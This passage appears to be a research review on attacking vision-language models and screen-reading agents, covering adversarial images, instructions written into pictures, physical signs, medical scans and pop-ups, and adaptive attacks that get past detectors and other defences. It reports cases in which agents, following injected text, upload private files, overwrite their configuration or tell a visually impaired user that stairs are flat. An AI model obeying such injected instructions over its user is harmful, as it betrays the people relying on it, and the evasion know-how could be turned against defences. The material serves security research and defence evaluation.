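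The tests used recorded screenshots for 163 tasks on 137 websites. The attacker might want the agent to click a button in the advertisement. SeeAct, one of the two agents, first describes its next action and then finds the matching element on the page. An attack on SeeAct counted as a success only if both stages followed the attacker's intended action. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. WebInject is an earlier gradient attack that can alter the whole screenshot.

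| Agent | Model | WebInject | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | LLaVA-1.6 | 75.4 | 90.4 |
| SeeAct | Llama 3.2 11B | 18.4 | 70.2 |
| SeeAct | Phi-4 Multimodal | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| SeeAct | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.7 | 95.6 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.8 | 98.5 |

Readable instructions in the same region succeeded 3.7% to 44.2% of the time. The comparison with WebInject is less certain, because Dai and colleagues had to rebuild that method and left out the part that prepares it for different monitors.

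Thirty people also compared MIRAGE's screenshots with those of five other attacks and picked the one that looked malicious. According to the paper's text, they picked MIRAGE 8 times, but the counts in its table add up to 22 of 300. Either figure shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than the alternatives, but not that people would overlook it, since every comparison included a more obvious attack.

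MIRAGE's attacker knows more than most advertisers would. The search needs the model's weights and takes about an hour per image. It also optimises the image for a particular screenshot and request, whereas a real advertiser would have to predict both. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the need for gradients limits the attack on closed models and leave transfer to future work.

### Whether adversarial images transfer

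Most users of closed models would be at risk only if an image built on an open model also worked on the closed one. GCG's text suffixes had transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so researchers had reason to expect that images would transfer too.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) largely contradicted that expectation. The study covered more than 40 models with different encoders, language models and training data, and looked for images that would jailbreak models not used in the search. It found no broad transfer. The images partly worked on models that had started from the same initial weights and then received extra training. They did not transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. Two-stage training fits the projection module first and then trains it together with the language model, while one-stage training skips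 the first step. This suggests that the connection between encoder and language model has to match for an image to transfer.

The study suggests that an image may have too many adjustable values. Having so many makes the search easier, but the search can then find a solution that depends on quirks of one model and may fail on others. This would fit the results for RAILS, whose shorter text suffixes transferred better.

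Bailey and colleagues found single images that each controlled several models, but they had used all of those models in the search. Their result therefore doesn't show that such an image will work on a model that wasn't used in the search.

Several papers from 2026 report much better transfer, but mostly for a different goal. In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used ALBEF, an older open model that matches pictures with captions, to build the attack images. The search moves the picture's vector away from its own captions and towards unrelated ones. They then asked other models, as a yes-or-no question, whether the picture showed what a caption described, and counted the wrong answers. The table gives the closed models' error rates in per cent.

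| Model | Without an attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.88 | 78.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.00 | 79.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6.96 | 52.06 |
| Claude 4.5 | 21.80 | 79.02 |

These models are all several versions old, but the increases are large. The images may not account for all of them, because Li and colleagues also replaced up to one word in each caption. If the new word doesn't fit the picture, "no" is the right answer, not a mistake by the model. The results on closed models do not separate the effect of the caption from that of the image.

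Zhang and colleagues' black-box tests provide better evidence for images alone. Images prepared on open CLIP models fooled Claude Opus 4 about a third of the time. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues also try to make attacks transfer between models that match images with text. Their method combines gradients from earlier rounds at random and keeps the combinations that help, so the search depends less on the source model's current gradient. The attack is again meant to break the match between a picture and its caption.

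None of these attacks makes a closed model obey an instruction. A wrong answer about a picture can still do harm, for instance if the model moderates images or helps a blind user. But an attacker who wants an agent to send an email needs a specific output rather than just any wrong answer.

The difference is likely because encoders learn from similar pictures and captions, so they tend to represent the same content similarly. Pushing an image away from "dog" in one encoder may also push it away from "dog" in another. But the exact words a model writes depend on its own projection module and language model. Yang and colleagues' comparison of older attacks fits this explanation. An attack that directly optimised the source model's output succeeded on about 15% of images on other models, averaged across the paper's results table. One that moved the image's CLIP vector towards a picture of the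 target object succeeded on 41%.

CrossMPI is the strongest counterexample, because its images had to produce a chosen answer and often did so on models other than the ones they were built on. But that answer was usually the name of an object, which is closer to a wrong description than to a command. Yang and colleagues tested no closed models, and their success rate on Qwen2.5-VL was low even when they built the images on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. On ImageNet photographs, the older CLIP attack succeeded more often than CrossMPI against Qwen2.5-VL (56% compared with 29%).

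The number of black-box studies can therefore be misleading. Of the 65 studies in Jain and colleagues' survey, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box access. But only 14 are mainly about controlling what the model does, while 20 are about causing errors and 21 about jailbreaks.

### Smoothing defences against patches

Defenses for image models against small pixel changes have improved slowly. Bailey and colleagues cite a standard test on tiny photographs, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, in which the best accuracy under attack rose from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

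Smoothing disrupts the attack rather than making the model itself more robust. Sun and colleagues found that randomly blacking out enough of a patch's pixels usually stopped it from controlling LLaVA-1.5. Their method, SmoothVLM, blacks out random pixels across the whole image because a defender doesn't know where the patch is. It makes several such copies, runs the model on each, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

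The vote can greatly reduce the attacker's chances. If the attack has an independent 20% chance of surviving on each of nine copies, it wins a majority only 2% of the time. But if that chance is 60%, it wins a majority 73% of the time, so the vote helps the attacker once the patch is more likely than not to survive the masking on each copy.

The SmoothVLM defence lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 to between 0% and 5%. With it, the models recovered the content of the original image in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases, so at the lower end they failed about a third of the time. The defence also has to run the model several times for each image. The published algorithm uses a second language model to decide whether each answer matches the attacker's target text. A real defender would not know that text and would have to group the answers by meaning, which could be less reliable.

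Yang and colleagues extended the result to changes spread over the whole image. Against CrossMPI images built on a MiniGPT-4 model, SmoothVLM kept the ASR below 10% on all five target models, including the source model, where the attack always succeeded on one dataset without a defence. Resaving the image as a compressed JPEG reduced the ASR to between 6% and 25%. Many websites recompress uploaded pictures, so some attacks may fail before the image reaches the model. A third defence, which gives the model parts of the image and adds a correcting prompt, still let 72% of attacks through in one case.

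CrossMPI's search had accounted for rotation, blur and noise, but not for this masking. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the masking and optimises the patch over many random masks. The search did not reach the loss it needed within 8,000 rounds, and its patches rarely worked. Sun and colleagues argue that averaging over masks makes the attack impractical, because an ordinary search already takes half an hour and this one would take at least ten times as long. But five hours on one graphics processor is less than Bailey and colleagues allowed for a single image. Carlini and colleagues' brute-force tests also give reason for caution about the failed search, since the text attacks they tested failed in most cases where a working input was known to exist.

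## Readable instructions placed in images, scenes and screens

An attacker can also write words in a picture. A vision-language model that reads them may treat them as an instruction, as it might treat a line in an email. This method requires no gradients or copy of the model, and it has worked more often than pixel changes against closed models.

### From wrong labels to instructions

Text in images misled image models before those models could hold a conversation. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls these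 typographic attacks and reports that photographs of handwritten text often work too. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, a note with the word "iPod" made CLIP mistake an apple for an iPod.

CLIP only matches pictures with captions, so a word written in a picture can at most make it match the picture with the wrong caption. A vision-language model generates text, so an attacker can use words in a picture to instruct it to produce something unrelated to the picture, such as a link or a tool call. The attack works only if the model reads the words and acts on them, even though they did not come from the user.

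Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, used a picture of a tiger to test separately whether models could read text in an image and whether they would obey it. Every model could read the text. When it told the model to give a greeting instead of a description, only Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed. When it told the model to answer as if the animal were a cat, only the two GPT models did. The models that obeyed neither instruction had 3 to 32 billion weights. Zhu concludes that larger models are more exposed because they are better at following instructions. This would also explain why Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not control LLaVA and PandaGPT with visible text in 2023. But one picture is little evidence, and the models differed in training as well as size.

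### Written words compared with pixel changes

Zhu then compared embedded text with gradient-based pixel changes on Llava-Next-72B. The model had to choose the breed of the cat or dog in each of 500 photographs from four options, and the attacker wanted it to choose a particular wrong one. Both methods had the same limit on how far they could change each pixel value. The text attack finds areas of even colour and shifts the pixels there just enough to form letters.

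Gradients for a model with 72 billion weights took too much computation, so Zhu prepared the pixel changes on smaller networks. Zhu made one version in 50 rounds on a LLaVA model with 7 billion weights, and the other in 400 rounds on the vision encoder that both models share. Those 400 rounds moved the image's vector towards the average for the target breed. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the model chose the attacker's answer.

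| Largest change per value (of 255 levels) | Embedded text | Pixel changes from the smaller model | Pixel changes from the shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 65.4 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| 32 | 76.6 | 9.4 | 12.6 |

The text figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of 15 combinations of letter size and number of repetitions. The pixel figures are also optimistic, because the attacker could alter the image after the software had resized it. When the attacker could alter only the original file, the pixel attacks scored between 4.0% and 5.4%. Without any attack, the model was wrong 9% of the time, so it would have picked the attacker's breed about 3% of the time.

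In Zhu's experiment, readable text worked better than pixel changes carried over from another model. This doesn't establish that text would also beat a gradient search on the target's own weights, and Hofer and colleagues' comparison of GCG and TAP on GPT-5 has the same limit. But most attackers of closed models don't have access to the weights, so they are in the position Zhu tested.

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) made a harder comparison on much newer models. Each of 100 cases paired a scanned document with an ordinary question about it. An attack counted as a success only if the model called the attacker's tool with exactly the right name and arguments. The table gives success rates in per cent.

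| Model | Best of three pixel attacks | Plain written instruction | Fixed text that displays the wanted reply | Displayed reply, after a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 18 | 32 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0 | 24 | 78 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 0 | 41 | 100 |

The text in the last two columns shows the model the opening of the reply that the attacker wants, rather than explaining a task. The model only has to repeat that opening, and it can still answer the user's question afterwards. In the last column, a second language model rewrites the text in a loop like PAIR's, starting from wordings that had worked before.

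That search could test up to 1,600 wordings (32 per round for 50 rounds), while each pixel attack produced one image, so the fixed text is the fairer comparison. Its lead over pixel changes is only four cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and six on GPT-5.5. Still, one pixel attack scored 0% on every target, including larger models from the Qwen and InternVL families, even though it had optimised its images on three small open models from those families.

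Text transferred better between models, since any model that can read it gets the same words. Wordings optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper also reports figures of 43% and 46%, but these match the transfer rates divided by the success rate of a direct search on each target.

These results also complicate Zhu's point about size. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 read far better than any model in Zhu's test, but they nearly always ignored plain instructions in images. Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest that models are trained less on following instructions in images than in text, and so treat words in a picture as content rather than as instructions. A model must be able to read the words for the attack to work, but training can evidently offset much of that vulnerability.

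### How visible the text has to be

People may notice words in a picture, so attackers have a reason to make them faint or small. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this reduces the attack's success, using photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The researchers first wrote 12 differently worded instructions in bright, central text. GPT-4-turbo printed the attacker's string between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the wording.

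Attempts to make the text inconspicuous sharply reduced success. The best combination of wording and appearance reached 64%. Two other ways of blending the text into the background peaked at 25% and 10%, and the one that peaked at 10% hid the letters best. In a separate test of small lettering, average success fell from 38% at the largest of five sizes to 0% at the smallest. Models, like people, read text by the contrast between letters and background, so a change that hides words from people tends to hide them from models too.

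The 64% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attack. The model received a picture and no user request, so no other instruction competed with the one in the picture. Nagaraja and colleagues report no test of whether people overlooked the text. Their counts imply 100 queries per wording in the size test. They queried each image five times, so that would mean only 20 images. The target was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, and the newer models in the previous table resisted plain instructions far better.

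### Signs in front of a camera

An attacker who cannot alter an image file may still be able to place written instructions in the scene it shows. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with instructions on paper bags, books, screens and posters. The attacker never queries the system and does not know what the user will ask, but does know the assistant's name. In a small test, all four models followed a sign that addressed them by the right name but not one that used the wrong name.

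The method has a language model write about 100 candidate texts and keeps the one that an open model reads most reliably. It then uses CLIP's attention to choose where in the scene to place the object carrying the text. In simulated streets and buildings, the attack's success rate was above 70% against most of the ten models, but it never exceeded 35% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. In tests on a small vehicle with a camera, six models had to choose the vehicle's next movement, and they followed the sign 80% to 98% of the time.

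The attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five. From an angle of 60 degrees, the attack succeeded only 3% to 31% of the time, although the paper describes it as highly robust to viewpoint. The paper also used a loose measure of success, counting any reply that contained the attacker's word. It gives no rate for the same scenes without the sign, so some of these replies may have contained the word for another reason.

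In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) photographed printed signs in real rooms through Meta's smart glasses and tested 12 models on more than 200 pictures. In one scenario, a visually impaired wearer asks whether the way ahead is safe, and a sign near a staircase tells the model to call the floor flat. The study used a stricter measure of success, counting the attack as failed if the model mentioned that its answer came from the sign.

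GPT-4o's results varied widely between tests. Ling and colleagues' signs controlled it 93% of the time at one metre and 91% at two metres, but in the tests with glasses, the figures were 26% and 5%. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in how success was measured and in the task, because it is easier to make a model produce a single word than a false account of the scene.

Larger Qwen models were misled more often. At one metre, the attack succeeded 7% of the time against the Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion weights and 26% against the one with 72 billion. For Qwen3-VL, the rate was 29% with 30 billion weights and 67% with 235 billion. In bright photographs taken within two metres, the staircase signs misled Qwen3-VL-235B every time, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 62% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Most of these rates match whole numbers out of 26, so a single photograph changes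 them by about four percentage points. The highest real-world rate in the abstract, 60%, is lower than several of these results and may be an average.

### Medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, studied whether injected text could make a model overlook cancer. They used 18 images of confirmed tumours, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. The injected text told the model to call the organ healthy. The table gives the percentage of answers that missed the tumour.

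| Model | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

Clusmann and colleagues define attack success as the difference between the two columns, which is 67 points for GPT-4o. That is at least 86% of the tumours GPT-4o would otherwise have reported (67 out of 78). The second column combines results for text typed into the prompt, text in the same picture, and text in a picture sent just before.

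Faint lettering worked about as well as clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate was 69% with clear lettering and 14% with faint lettering, which is lower than the rate without any injection. The test used only 18 images, so chance can affect its results this much.

The attacker needs access to the image before it is passed to the model, for example at an outside imaging provider or through a malicious browser extension. Someone with that access could also edit a tumour out of a scan, though adding a sentence to the image takes less skill.

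A follow-up study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), overlaid surgical videos with false statements instead of instructions, such as a claim that the system had detected no bleeding. It tested four models on 100 clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. When the overlay stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. A brief overlay near the start or end lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only to 71% or 73%.

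Overlays showing a false alarm also lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3% on ten clips without bleeding. The attack is closer to the note on the apple than to an injected command, because the model still answers the user's question but relies on the false overlay.

The researchers also asked the models to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding. The overlay made these descriptions less accurate too, and the researchers concluded that it disrupts perception, not just the final answer. However, a model that has already accepted the overlay may instead be writing descriptions to match it.

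### Agents that read screens

A wrong description can mislead a user, but an agent may act on a page before anyone has looked at it. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The attacker used a pop-up, chat message or email to tell the agent to do things such as upload a private file, delete data or run a command.

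VPI-Bench covers two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines it as an agent that receives no page text and finds its click targets by sight. In VPI-Bench, it can also open local files and run commands. A browser-use agent works only inside the browser, but it can read the page's underlying code as well as see the page. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's whole task.

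| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Browser use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Browser use, GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

The highest rate for computer use, 51%, comes from 20 successes in 39 runs on 13 cases. The 100% rate for browser use comes from 19 cases, each run three times. The browser-use figures are also weak evidence about images because the injected words were in the page's code too, so an agent could have followed them without looking at the screen. *SnapGuard* (2026) avoids this problem because it covers web agents that work from screenshots alone.

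Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the computer-use agents' lower rates. Claude Sonnet 3.7's results on Amazon give this some support, since its rate was 32% with those defences and 100% in the browser framework without them. On Messenger, however, its rate was higher with the defences. The two frameworks also had different attacker tasks and tools, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the defences.

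Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.67% of the time when the user asked for replies to emails, but 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something is more plausible when the agent is already writing messages. An attack's success also depended on the model's skill. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, attempted 79% of the attacks on Amazon and completed none.

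The pop-ups and messages were clearly visible, and the tests assume the user was not watching. The models are also several generations old. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues wrote instructions in VPI-Bench's style into scanned documents, the success rate on newer commercial models was at most 18%. This does not show how newer agents would do on VPI-Bench itself, because a pop-up on a shopping page may be more convincing than a stray line in a document.

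### Extracting and filtering the text

A defender can use optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into characters, to find suspicious words before the model sees the image. Li, Wang and colleagues built such a filter for smart glasses. OCR locates each piece of text, a small language model scores how likely the text is to be a malicious instruction, and the software blurs anything scoring above 0.7.

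On Qwen3-VL-235B, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 12% and 15% in the three decision scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 still gave the attacker's answer about the stairs 23% of the time, down from 62%. The paper describes the harm to ordinary use as limited but gives no figures. The signs were also fairly explicit, and nobody had worded them to get a low score.

Ling and colleagues compared two simpler filters. Masking all text was the strongest defence they tried, but it also removes street names, exit signs and prices, which users often ask about. Masking only certain keywords kept more of the useful text but let more attacks through, because an instruction doesn't have to contain any particular word. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene also reduced attack success, though by less than masking all text. In VPI-Bench, a warning in the system prompt had no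 consistent effect.

Every OCR filter depends on the OCR program reading text at least as well as the model does. If the program misses small, slanted or faint text, the filter won't block it. Pixel changes found by gradient search contain no text, so OCR can't detect them. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest giving the model a written description instead of the image, but the model that writes the description has to read the same words and may repeat them in the description.

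A defence can also fail by covering only one kind of input. OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to the chat service Discord, wraps strangers' messages in warnings. In a simulation of OpenClaw, Chen, Tsai and colleagues searched at length for a text-only attack that would make GPT-5.5 overwrite its own configuration files, but found none. When they added an image, they succeeded in 90% of cases.

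If a picture shows a staircase and a sign saying the floor is flat, the sign contains no command for a filter to find, just as an email with a false payment date contains none. To reject the sign, the filter would have to compare its words with the staircase, which a program that reads only the extracted text cannot do.

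## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the input against the particular defence under test. GCG's injections rarely got past the detector PIGuard in the tests by Geng and colleagues, but they were not designed to evade it. An attacker whose input is blocked by a detector can change the text and try again.

Defences intervene at different points. A prompt-level defence adds text to the model's input, such as a warning or markers around outside content. A detector is a separate program, often a small classifier, that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Developers can also train the model to ignore injected instructions. An action-level defence checks or restricts the agent's tool calls, regardless of what the agent has read. The survey by Wang and colleagues also covers 41 defence papers, of which 18 work on the text,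 7 on the model and 16 on the agent's execution.

### Why a fixed set of attacks proves little

Suppose a company collects 1,000 known injections and trains a detector that blocks them all. Its 100% score is an average over those known wordings, but an attacker needs only one new wording that gets through, and the score doesn't measure how hard that is to find. *AutoPI* (2026) describes such a result as robustness to a frozen distribution, which a real attacker has no reason to stick to.

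A fixed set of attacks can also be too weak to reveal differences between defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried AgentDojo's standard injection template on GPT-5-mini with each of seven defences and with none. It never worked, so the undefended model appeared as secure as the defended ones. A search for better wordings then succeeded in 75% of the undefended cases.

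Defence papers nevertheless test mainly against hand-written templates, according to a survey by Wang and colleagues. All five benchmarks in the survey also use template attacks. By contrast, 14 of the 37 attack papers they counted optimise their attacks automatically, most of them with black-box methods such as genetic search. The count stops in October 2025, the month in which Nasr and colleagues published their tests.

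An adaptive test lets the attacker know how the defence works, see its response to each attempt, and keep trying up to a stated limit. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows every technical detail except secret credentials. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes an action-level defence and gives the attacker a description of it, a record of the tool calls it blocked, and 200 attempts per case.

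### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The attacks came from gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. For each defence, they ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work. The papers proposing these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against ten of the 12.

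Most of the injection defences were tested with the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new injections per round, a second model graded the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after 800 queries. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score. In the table, which gives percentages, the template columns show results for AgentDojo's fixed injection, and the last column shows the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini completed.

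| Defence | Template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Template, GPT-5-mini | Search, GPT-5-mini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
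| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on these two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Meta-SecAlign-70B, an injection-resistant model, with spotlighting added. On Gemini, spotlighting barely affected even the static attack template, and the median successful search took 14 queries with spotlighting and 13 without it. On GPT-5-mini, the search succeeded only 47% and 69% of the time. The researchers expect that a larger budget would close that gap, but they did not test it.

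Of four detectors (Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor), PIGuard resisted attacks best, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. A detector that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks by accident, and its makers would have to loosen it before anyone could use it.

Training the model to resist attacks also failed. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The same kind of attacker evaded Data Sentinel, a detector that hides a secret test phrase in its own prompt, and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

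For the two jailbreak defences, an attack succeeds when it elicits harmful content rather than a tool call. Reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on adversarial examples, and 98% against RPO, which adds an optimised text to the prompt. Gradient search reached 96% against RPO. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless call gradient attacks on text unreliable, because small changes in wording can change the output greatly and unpredictably, and they recommend methods that work on the text directly. The 96% result does not refute this, because they ran the gradient attack only on RPO, not on any of the ten injection defences, and saw no measurable difference between the attacks that succeed against prompt-level defences and those that succeed against the undefended model.

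More than 500 people took part in the human test, a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Much of that lead comes from the number of people taking part. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search, which had only one run per scenario.

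Single submissions usually failed. Each defence was tested in only one scenario. In MELON's scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, and 0.4% worked with the defence, so MELON clearly made the attack harder but not impossible. In PromptGuard's scenario, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with the detector (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), so the mix of people and attempts must affect the rate a good deal.

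### What knowledge, feedback and budget each contribute

Tests of MELON are among the few that measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and flags a tool call as injected if both runs produce it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. An attacker who had the paper and the code learned to write injections that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* automates this kind of study by using coding assistants such as Claude Code to read a defence's source code, find its hidden prompts and assumptions, and write attacks. These attacks raised success rates against the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT by up to 50–60%.

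Geng and colleagues tested the effect of feedback. Their attacker, a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights, first rewrites an injection in ten different styles. It then makes the injection subtler if the defence detects it, or more forceful if the target model ignores it. The table gives average percentages over 13 datasets for a target that is also a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Utility is the score on the user's task without an attack.

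| Defence | Fixed combined template, ASR | Feedback attack, ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 99 | 74 |
| PISanitizer | 4 | 86 | 74 |
| SecAlign++ | 7 | 21 | 58 |
| DataFilter | 22 | 58 | 63 |
| PromptArmor | 58 | 92 | 74 |
| Data Sentinel | 12 | 45 | 55 |
| PromptGuard | 25 | 92 | 66 |
| Attention Tracker | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| PIGuard | 22 | 79 | 72 |

PISanitizer, which tries to remove injections from the text, looked like the best choice against the template attack, with almost no successful attacks and no loss of utility. Against the feedback attack, it did worse than five of the other seven defences. Attention Tracker kept successful attacks near zero by rejecting nearly everything. Some of the rise in each row comes from giving the attacker many attempts, which also raised the success rate against the undefended model from 72% to 99%.

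A test of much newer models shows the effect of budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that injections taken from a public red-teaming competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. They then attacked with 16 agents that tried injections on the target, shared notes and had up to 320 queries between them. The goal in each of the 100 scenarios was to trigger a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor.

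When Gemini 4 Argon wrote the attacks, it was also the most robust target, resisting in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 34% to 10%, and the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ended at 1%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the attacks, Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 queries, so a perfect score may only mean that the attacker was too weak. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for the attacks to separate resistance to injected instructions from general caution about harm. Such goals probably make the attacks easier, because they are less likely to trigger a refusal.

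### Pop-ups rewritten to get past web-agent defences

Few tests of agents that read screens had attackers adapt to the defence until November 2026, when *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* introduced AdaptiveVPI. The test has 360 pages, half for computer-use agents, which see only screenshots, and half for browser-use agents. Each half combines ten real websites with six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a false sign-in page or granting a permission.

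The pop-ups look like ordinary web messages, such as a request to confirm that the visitor is human or a notice that the session has expired. The button's address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defence that uses only the screenshot cannot check where the click leads.

The attacker, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives a description of the defence and its response to each attempt. In each of up to ten rounds, it can reword the pop-up and change the background. The researchers then run the chosen page three more times so that a single lucky run doesn't count as a success. They record diversion (the agent reaches the attacker's page), engagement (it interacts with that page) and compromise (it carries out the attacker's goal).

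With adaptation, the compromise rate averaged over the defences was 91.87% for computer-use agents and 91.99% for browser-use agents. Without adaptation, the averages work out at 78% and 81%, so most of this success came from the pages themselves. With neither defences nor adaptation, the pages compromised 92.0% and 89.3% of runs. The table shows compromise rates (%) for some of the defences.

| Defence | Kind | Computer use, fixed | Computer use, adaptive | Browser use, fixed | Browser use, adaptive |
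|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B | Detector | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard | Detector | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction | Action-level | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| In-Context Defense | Prompt-level | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| WASP's warning | Prompt-level | 97.2 | 98.7 | 93.7 | 97.4 |

Adapting the attack mattered most where the fixed pages had done badly. SnapGuard's early success was largely accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and the plain borders in the browser screenshots triggered that check. Other gains must have come from the rewritten pop-ups being more persuasive, not from evasion, because two of the detectors never raised an alarm on the fixed pages in either setting, yet the compromise rate with those detectors still rose by four to seven points.

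The three levels help separate the effect of a defence from the agent's own behaviour. With SnapGuard and the fixed pages, 76.7% of computer-use runs reached the attacker's page, but none interacted with it because the alarm was raised first. However, 15.3% of browser-use runs also reached the page without interacting with it when there was no defence.

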